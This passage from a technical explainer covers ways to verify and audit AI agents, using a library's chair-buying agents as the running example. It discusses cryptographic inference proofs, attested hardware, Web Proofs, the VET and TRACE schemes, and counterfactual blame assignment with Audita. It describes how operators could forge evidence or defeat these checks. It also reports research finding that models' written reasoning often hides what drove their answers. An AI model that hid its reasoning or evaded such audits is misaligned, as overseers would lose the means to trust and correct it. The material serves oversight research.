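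| System | Model | What a proof covers | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | One forward pass | 803 s, plus 986 s to commit to the weights |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | One token | About 22 s on a CPU |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | A transcript of 512 tokens | 0.40 s per token |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | A complete answer | 0.34 s per token |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | A complete answer | 0.70 s per token |
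| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens, with sampling and the point where the answer stops | 92.5 s on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | By default, one token after a window of 1,024 | 111 tokens per second on one H100 |

The figures in the last row need the most care. They come from Solberg, who is comparing FlashProve, Anthropic's system, with a competing product. The 111 tokens per second include every token in the window, but the default proof certifies only the token after the window, so a batch of 24 windows takes about 221 seconds and certifies 24 tokens. The model size in the table is also misleading, because the model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider cuts an answer short. It does hide the weights, and its proofs are only about 18.8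 MB.

*NanoZK* (2026) projects a time of about two minutes for GPT-2 on 12 GPUs, but its measurements of a full layer stop at a sixth of GPT-2's width. In August 2026, the company Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. According to noze, the company called these alpha results, didn't name its proof system, and released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test.

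zkAgent's results are the most relevant to agents. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) describes it as taking minutes per query, too long for a personal assistant. That fits the table, since 512 tokens at 0.40 seconds each take almost three and a half minutes. In their May revision, Wang and colleagues report 99.74 seconds to prove a complete coding-assistant run and 0.28 seconds to check it. A library ordering chairs can wait that long, but GPT-2 is much too weak to do the buying.

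Basu would replace proofs with receipts that the agent's software signs after each tool call, which adds less than 15 milliseconds per response. These receipts reveal when a model invents a tool result, but they don't help the resident, because the same secret key both makes and checks them. The resident would need the library's key to check a receipt, and anyone with the key could forge one.

### Attested hardware

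Some processors can run a program in a protected area known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), with encrypted memory that the machine's administrator can't read. The processor can then report which program is inside. For the buying agent, this would work as follows:

1. The library starts the agent and its model in the protected area. The hardware hashes the software as it loads, and this hash is called the measurement.
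2. The program creates a signing key that never leaves the protected area.
3. An outsider sends a fresh random number, so that the library can't reuse an old reply. Prem, a company that sells access to models on such hardware, has the customer's device do this.
4. The processor signs a quote that contains the measurement, the random number and the program's public key.
5. The outsider checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, then compares the measurement with that of the published software.
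6. The program signs each answer together with a hash of its prompt.

A resident who becomes suspicious a month later can't use a new random number to obtain a quote for the earlier date, so a witness should request quotes at regular intervals and keep them. Either the measurement must also cover the weights, or the attested program must hash them when it loads them. Otherwise the library could run approved software with a different model.

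Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype for private chats on an H100 GPU. The protection added less than 1% to the response time with a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

Attestation can also keep weights secret. In a scheme sketched by Anthropic and Pattern Labs and summarised by noze, a server releases decryption keys only to a machine with the right measurement. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues run safety tests inside a TEE so that neither the model's provider nor the auditor has to trust the other with confidential data. The same approach would suit an auditor who reruns logged prompts at a provider.

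The resident has to trust the chipmakers, which were Nvidia and AMD in Hazy Research's demonstration on Microsoft's Azure. The resident must also trust anyone with physical access to the hardware. Since 2025, researchers have shown that such a person can place a device between a server's processor and its memory and, in some cases, recover the keys that sign quotes. An attacker with such a key can use an ordinary computer to sign a quote for software that never ran. According to noze, Nvidia's own description of its protected mode excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

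That exclusion is a bigger problem in public auditing than in ordinary cloud use. A company that rents a protected server wants to keep its data from the cloud provider, which has little reason to open up its own machines. In the audit, the resident suspects the library, which may keep the server in its own basement, where it could open the machine. The library should therefore rent the hardware from a company that gains nothing from helping it cheat.

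A valid quote also leaves much of what surrounds the protected program unverified. Prem warns that its attestation covers the model but doesn't prove how every part of the service behind it schedules requests. If the library's log is outside the TEE, the library can delete signed answers it doesn't like.

### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to turn these quotes into a standard record for agents. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August 2026 that the Linux Foundation would govern the specification. A TRACE record links the hardware environment to the software that ran, the policies that applied, the classification of the data and the tools the agent used. The format and the roles of the parties come from existing internet standards, including the IETF's design for publicly checkable signed statements.

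OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing for AI, developed the specification with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. In a press release about its funding, OPAQUE (2026) listed Intel's investment arm among its investors and quoted TII's chief executive calling the institute "both an investor and a partner". AMD and Intel also make the chips on which such records depend. These interests don't make the format unsound, but they give a resident reason to look for tests by people outside this group.

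A TRACE record shows what the measured software reported, though OPAQUE's chief executive says that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did". If the record names the purchasing policy but doesn't include the approved list and the quotes, the resident can't re-evaluate the rule and has to accept the software's result. The nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in the first ten weeks show interest among developers, but they don't show how many agents use it, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

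### Proving which server sent a web page

Neither a proof of the model's computation nor an attestation of the agent's software shows that supplier A quoted 41 euros. The encrypted connection to A's website doesn't show it on its own either, because in TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, both sides share the same keys once the connection is open. The library could therefore write a false page and encrypt it exactly as A's server would.

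Methods known as zkTLS or Web Proofs prevent this by adding a third party, the notary. In the version Grigor and colleagues use, the library's software and the notary jointly operate the connection, which neither can complete alone. A's server handles the connection like any other visit and needs no new software. Only the library can read the page. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, and the library later reveals the price while keeping its password hidden.

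The same method works for a hosted model. It can show, without the provider's help, that the provider's server sent the answer "order from A" in reply to a particular request. Like the provider's own signature, it doesn't show which model ran.

The notary must be independent, because a library that controls it can forge any page. Grigor and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing in their design stops an operator from presenting an old proof, and suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers. Without them, the library could collect proofs of A's price every day for a month and publish the one that makes A look cheapest.

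An alternative that needs fewer resources is to send each request through an attested proxy running in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The proxy records and signs each reply, but it reads everything in plain text, so it is better suited to fetching public prices than to handling confidential prompts.

### VET

Grigor and colleagues designed VET to combine such pieces into evidence about a whole agent. The first author had a fellowship from EZKL, which makes proof software, but the finished system relies mainly on Web Proofs.

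Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and the kind of proof each must supply. For the buying agent, the document might require a Web Proof for the hosted model and a TEE proxy for the suppliers' price pages. The document also contains hashes of the code that turns the agent's text into web requests and extracts the answers. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identifier, so the library can't replace the model without changing the identifier.

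To check an order, the resident verifies the proof for every step, then tests whether the steps fit together. The price that a supplier's server sent must match the price in the model's next prompt, and the order must appear in the model's answer. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is sound against any attacker that every component can withstand. But an attacker needs to defeat only one component, so an honest price proxy can't protect the order if the notary is corrupt.

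They measured the delay with requests of 500 bytes and answers of 1 KB. The model's own response time is included in each figure.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

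Web Proofs slow down in long conversations because each request repeats the earlier messages. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times the direct call, but by the 32nd message four of their five models had exceeded that figure, and Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model took almost eight times as long as a direct call. The size limit may be a bigger obstacle, because their own notaries accepted at most 64 KB in each direction per session and a prompt of 20,000 tokens is about 80 KB. The researchers suggest summarising older messages, which would bring back the problem of instructions disappearing from the summary.

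A demonstration trading agent reads market data through a TEE proxy and gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 through a Web Proof. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the Web Proof and 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through the proxy. Anyone can check the evidence that accompanies each trade, but the operator can still run the agent several times and choose which result to use.

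VET also covers only a single model that calls its tools in sequence. The library has three agents, and the price-checker requests its quotes in parallel. Grigor and colleagues leave such systems to future work. One could extend the method by treating the price-checker as a tool of the buying agent, with its own identity document, but nobody has tested whether the proofs stay manageable when agents call one another repeatedly.

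### Cost, secrecy and trust compared

| Method | Cost | What can stay secret | Whom or what the observer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | About one model run for each observer | Neither the prompt nor the weights | The reference software and the observer's own hardware |
| Cryptographic proof | 41 to 50 model runs for Sable, once; then seconds to a minute on one CPU core per check | Prompt and weights, if the proof is zero-knowledge | The cryptography and the checking software |
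| Attested hardware | Less than 1% extra time in Hazy Research's test | Prompt and weights | The chip makers, the attested software and everyone with physical access |
| Web Proof of a hosted model's answer | 1.2 to 8 times the delay of a direct call in VET's tests | Any part of the conversation that the check doesn't need | The notary, and the provider's word about its model |

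## Using re-execution to find which agent caused an outcome

A complete and untampered log can show what each agent did, but not which agent's action caused the outcome. Suppose that in a later purchase the library again has quotes of 41, 44 and 52 euros, and the buying agent orders 30 chairs from supplier B. The library pays 1,320 euros instead of 1,230. Before placing the order, the buying agent received two false warnings about supplier A. The price-checking agent wrote that A was out of stock, and the planning agent wrote that A had delivered late last year.

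For this order, the chain of responsibility that Nian and colleagues ask for would show what each agent passed to the others, but not whether the library would have saved the 90 euros if one of the agents had sent no messages.

The resident can investigate that with counterfactual re-execution, which means running part of the recorded run again with one thing changed:

1. Define the harm as a test that a program can apply, such as "the order did not go to the cheapest approved supplier".
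2. Restore the agents to their state just before the message in question.
3. Remove or replace the message, and list everything else that will stay as recorded.
4. Let the agents continue from there, so that later messages can change in response.
5. Apply the test again and see whether the harm has disappeared.

The result depends on what stays fixed and how the message is changed. If the resident also fixes the buying agent's order, the outcome cannot change. Deleting the price-checking agent's whole message would remove the quotes along with the false warning, and the buying agent might then buy nothing, so it is better to change only the sentence about A's stock. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run in this way, re-executes all later steps and searches for a small change that turns failure into success. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes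 a variant for several agents, which fixes the history before a decision and tries alternative messages from one agent.

A changed run also needs data that the log doesn't have. Without the warnings, the buying agent might ask A for a delivery date, a question it never asked in the original run. The resident needs a simulated supplier to answer it, so the conclusion depends on how accurate the simulation is.

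### A restart can change the result by itself

If the model samples its answers at random, a second run can end differently even though nobody changed anything. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this on 62 failed runs in a simulated back office, where agents handled refunds, orders and stock. They restarted each run at a random step with the agent's original action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. To avoid crediting a correction with this luck, they subtract a placebo:

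effect = success rate after the change − success rate after a restart with the original action

In one run, the agent's email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Supplying a better email led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo, an effect of 80 percentage points. Changing a refund one step earlier never led to success, while the placebo at that step succeeded three times out of five. Five continuations are too few to measure these rates well.

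Random sampling can also make an early agent seem responsible for an outcome it didn't affect. Suppose the buying agent chooses B in four runs out of ten, whatever the planning agent writes. If the resident draws a new planning message and lets the run continue, the order goes to A six times out of ten, and the planning agent seems to have caused the original order. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore selects the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome by more than chance, which here is the buying agent's choice. But if a false warning makes the buying agent choose B every time, drawing its choice again has no effect, so the rule selects the earlier step where an agent wrote the warning. Shah tested the rule only on small artificial models with known causes.

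A change can prevent the harm even if it comes after the first error. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed.

A failed run often has no single wrong step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined 596 failed runs of customer-service agents, looking for the action after which success became impossible. Replay found such an action in only 66 of them. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. Benchmarks usually label the last step of such a run as the decisive one, so a rule that always names the last step matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

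### Two messages that are each enough

For the order from B, assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The resident runs the purchase with every combination of the two warnings:

| Warnings that the buying agent receives | Order goes to |
|---|---|
| Both | B |
| Only the planning agent's | B |
| Only the price-checking agent's | B |
| Neither | A |

Removing either warning alone does not change the outcome, so a test that changes one message at a time identifies neither agent as a cause. Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined.

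The same test is wrong in the opposite way if the buying agent avoids A only after two warnings. Removing either warning then prevents the harm, so each agent that gave a warning appears fully responsible, and the two effects add up to twice the harm.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids both mistakes by averaging the difference each message makes over every order in which the messages could be added. In Shah's test of a failure that needed two steps, it gave the steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the expected total of 0.91. But it also gives each agent half when either warning is enough, so the resident can't tell from the scores whether both warnings were needed or either one was enough.

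Du and Chen use a grade from the theory of causation that does separate them:

grade = 1/(|X| + |W|)

X is a set of messages whose removal prevents the harm, with no unnecessary members. W contains whatever has to stay as recorded for the test to work. The bars mean the number of items in a set. If either warning alone is enough to cause the harm, X must contain both, and each agent gets 1/2. If the harm needs both warnings, each warning is an X by itself, and each agent gets 1. An agent that belongs to several such sets gets the highest of its grades from those sets. The grades needn't add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame.

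W matters when one agent would act if another didn't. Suppose the planning agent warns about A only if the price-checking agent hasn't. The log then contains only the price-checking agent's warning. When the resident removes it, the planning agent sends its own, and the order still goes to B. If the resident also keeps the planning agent silent, as it was in the original run, the order goes to A. X and W then have one item each, and the price-checking agent gets 1/2. Du and Chen prove that W is always empty in a simpler class of incidents, where removing a message can never help to cause the harm. They place all their scenario families in this class, so their tests barely exercise W.

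### How Audita reaches a verdict

Audita combines this grade with the signed messages and citations described earlier. It works through an incident in five steps:

1. It verifies each message's signature, citations, delivery receipts and Merkle proof. A message that fails counts as absent.
2. It tests whether the effect that each author declared took place and reached the outcome through a chain of citations. If not, the message can't be a cause.
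3. It searches the remaining messages for the sets X and W and computes the grades.
4. It checks whether each agent kept its registered duties, using only the agent's own messages and the inputs it received.
5. Before reporting a cause, it re-executes the incident without X and with W fixed. It drops the claim unless the risk of harm falls by at least a chosen margin, δ.

For the chairs, the library could register a duty for each agent. The price-checking agent must report the stock the supplier stated, the planning agent must report deliveries as its records show them, and the buying agent must choose the cheapest supplier that its inputs don't rule out.

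| Agent | Grade | Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-checking agent | 1/2 | Broken | Culpable |
| Planning agent | 1/2 | Broken | Culpable |
| Buying agent | 1 | Kept | Involved, but not culpable |

The buying agent has the highest grade because the library would have lost nothing without its order. Despite that grade, the duty check keeps the agent from being blamed.

If the planning agent's warning had arrived after the order, step 2 would remove it. The planning agent would get a grade of 0, though Audita would still report the broken duty. The price-checking agent's grade would rise to 1. If someone deleted the warning after the library had sealed the log, Audita would report the gap and give the price-checking agent a range from 1/2 to 1, because the remaining evidence fits both possibilities.

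Audita can also grade an agent's failure to act. If the planning agent had a duty to confirm the stock with A and didn't, the resident can insert the missing check and rerun the purchase. This covers some failures in which no action was decisive, but only if somebody registered the duty beforehand.

The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Observers can re-execute the models, tools and surroundings exactly.
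- Agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

Someone who stole the planning agent's key could sign the false warning, and Audita would assign responsibility to the planning agent. Du and Chen tested what happens when the assumption about the channel fails by leaving 31% of the coordination unrecorded. The audit then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not assign any of that share to innocent agents.

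Under these assumptions, an agent whose own recorded conduct fulfilled its duties can never be found culpable, even if the other agents conspire against it. In each of 600 simulated attacks, conspirators made an obedient agent a genuine cause of the harm, and Audita never found that agent culpable. Du and Chen derived the attacks from their theorems, so the simulations test whether the software follows the theory but not whether it withstands attacks that nobody has thought of.

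### Harmful errors that break no duty

Suppose the librarian asks for chairs that will last ten years. The buying agent keeps every duty, reading the available test reports and reasoning consistently, but it still causes the harm by picking a model that breaks after two years.

Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the agents' recorded messages and inputs can clear all dutiful conduct and also catch every wrong output that caused harm. The buying agent's choice was both dutiful and wrong, so the standard would have to clear it and flag it. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The more informative part of the proof shows that a standard meeting both demands would separate right answers from wrong ones, so the auditor would have to solve the task that the agent was given.

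The limit applies to judgements, such as how long a chair will last. When the chairs break, the town learns that the choice was bad from evidence outside the record, but this doesn't show that the agent was careless. The limit doesn't apply where a duty can require the correct answer. Anyone can multiply the price by the quantity, so the library can treat every wrong total as a breach.

### What the experiments measured

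Du and Chen ran Audita on language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen generated three sets of 480 cases, some with inserted faults. Only 57, 47 and 41 of these cases ended in a harmful outcome, so the comparison uses only 145 incidents.

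The same paper also introduces CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a factory with several robots. The table gives the responsibility error, which is the distance between the reported and true grades, so 0 is perfect. The CulpaBench column is an average over five kinds of accident.

| Method | Mathematics agents | CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
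| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 | – |

The comparison favours Audita because the "true" grades for the mathematics agents use its own definitions of cause and duty. In 138 of the 145 incidents, a solver and the aggregator were both causes, since the aggregator would have prevented the harm by performing its duty. A language model that must name one culprit can't give that answer. Du and Chen put the share of such incidents at 95% to 98%, but their counts range from 91% to 98%. Without the duties, Audita did no better than changing one message at a time, so its lead came from the duty standard and not from re-execution alone.

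Audita's lead over the Shapley value is less certain than its lead over the language model. The errors varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between the three sets. On the weakest model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the Shapley value had a lower error than Audita (0.041 versus 0.111). Audita's error was 0.037 lower with Llama-3.1-8B, but that comparison had only 25 usable incidents.

Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench shows that it computes its definition of responsibility correctly. A separately written program supplied the true grades, and comparing the two programs' results during development had exposed a bug in Audita. But both programs use the same definition, so the score can't show that a court or an insurer should accept that definition. Du and Chen based the benchmark's accidents on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those records had two causes that were each enough to produce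 the accident, so they took that case from legal and causal theory.

In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, Audita never named a culprit, while the language model used as a judge named one every time. The prompt had offered "NONE" as an answer.

When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duty standard, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The company that supplies the price-checking agent could therefore protect itself by writing duties that are easy to meet, such as "report the stock that seems most likely". The library should publish the duties before the run, as it does with its purchasing rule, and print them with any verdict.

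Searching for causes also becomes slow as the number of messages grows, because the time roughly doubles with each additional candidate. It rose from 0.92 seconds for eight candidates to 62 seconds for 14, and at that rate 30 would take about 47 days. If nobody can re-execute the run, Audita loses its advantage. On a public benchmark of 184 fixed logs, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models.

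### The price of a hosted model

If the library's agents use a hosted model, the resident has to replace the single exact re-execution with many runs and compare how often the harm occurs. Audita makes n runs with the suspected message and n without it. It reports a cause only if the measured risk falls by at least

δ + 2 × √(ln(4/α) / (2n))

where α is the accepted chance of wrongly reporting a given message. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. With 100 runs on each side, the measured risk must fall by δ plus about 0.30. With 1,000 runs, it must fall by δ plus about 0.09.

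Suppose δ is 0.10 and the order goes to B in 95% of the runs that include the suspected warning. With 100 runs on each side, the test detects the warning's effect only if the order goes to B in at most 55 of the runs without it. The test would usually miss a message that raised the risk from 70% to 95%. With 1,000 runs on each side, the limit is 756, so the test would usually catch that message. If each run takes ten model calls at 1.5 cents each, those 2,000 runs cost 300 euros, more than three times what the library lost.

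The formula is stricter than necessary. Applying the same statistical inequality directly to the difference between the two rates would reduce the extra 0.30 to about 0.17, and the 0.09 to about 0.05. But the 5% applies to each message separately, so the risk of a false accusation grows with the number of messages tested, as it does with repeated tolerance tests.

More runs don't help if the provider has changed the model since the purchase. Audita reports how closely the actions in the new runs match the recorded ones, and a low match may mean the model has changed.

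### Reproducing a decision and explaining it

Suppose the library uses an open model, and the resident reruns the buying agent and gets the order for B again, token for token. The match confirms that this model gives this answer to this input, but it doesn't show which part of the input mattered or how the model used it to arrive at B.

The log may include a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write out before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that this text can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. The paper calls an explanation faithful only if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how these factors guided the decision.

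To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer, researchers often put a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this unmentioned reliance as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning.

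Some of the evidence is more positive. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which a model's written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. It also cites a 2026 finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work in which faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Choosing the lowest of three prices is easy, so the buying agent may not need its written reasoning, and the resident should be cautious about relying on it.

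The resident can use counterfactual re-execution to check a stated reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose the buying agent wrote "A is out of stock, so I choose B". The resident removes the stock warning, but the order still goes to B because of the warning about late deliveries. The stated reason was incomplete, but it may have been genuine, since the stock warning alone would have been enough for the agent to choose B. A resident who tested only the stock warning could wrongly conclude that the agent had made up its reason.

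These tests connect only inputs with outputs. To study what happens in between, researchers need the model's activations, which outsiders can't get from a hosted model. Exact re-execution regenerates all the activations, so the library doesn't have to store them, and researchers can examine an old decision with methods that didn't exist when the agent made it.

Naagarajan and Streif recorded activations during 660 runs of customer-service agents and measured how far each step was from the average of the successful runs. A failed run scored as more unusual than a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a similar test on the text. For failures without a tool error, the figure for activations was only 62%, and its uncertainty range almost reached chance. Such a score can help an investigator decide which runs to read first, but it doesn't identify what the model was computing.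 It might also miss the order from B, because a buying agent that believes a false warning and avoids A is working normally.
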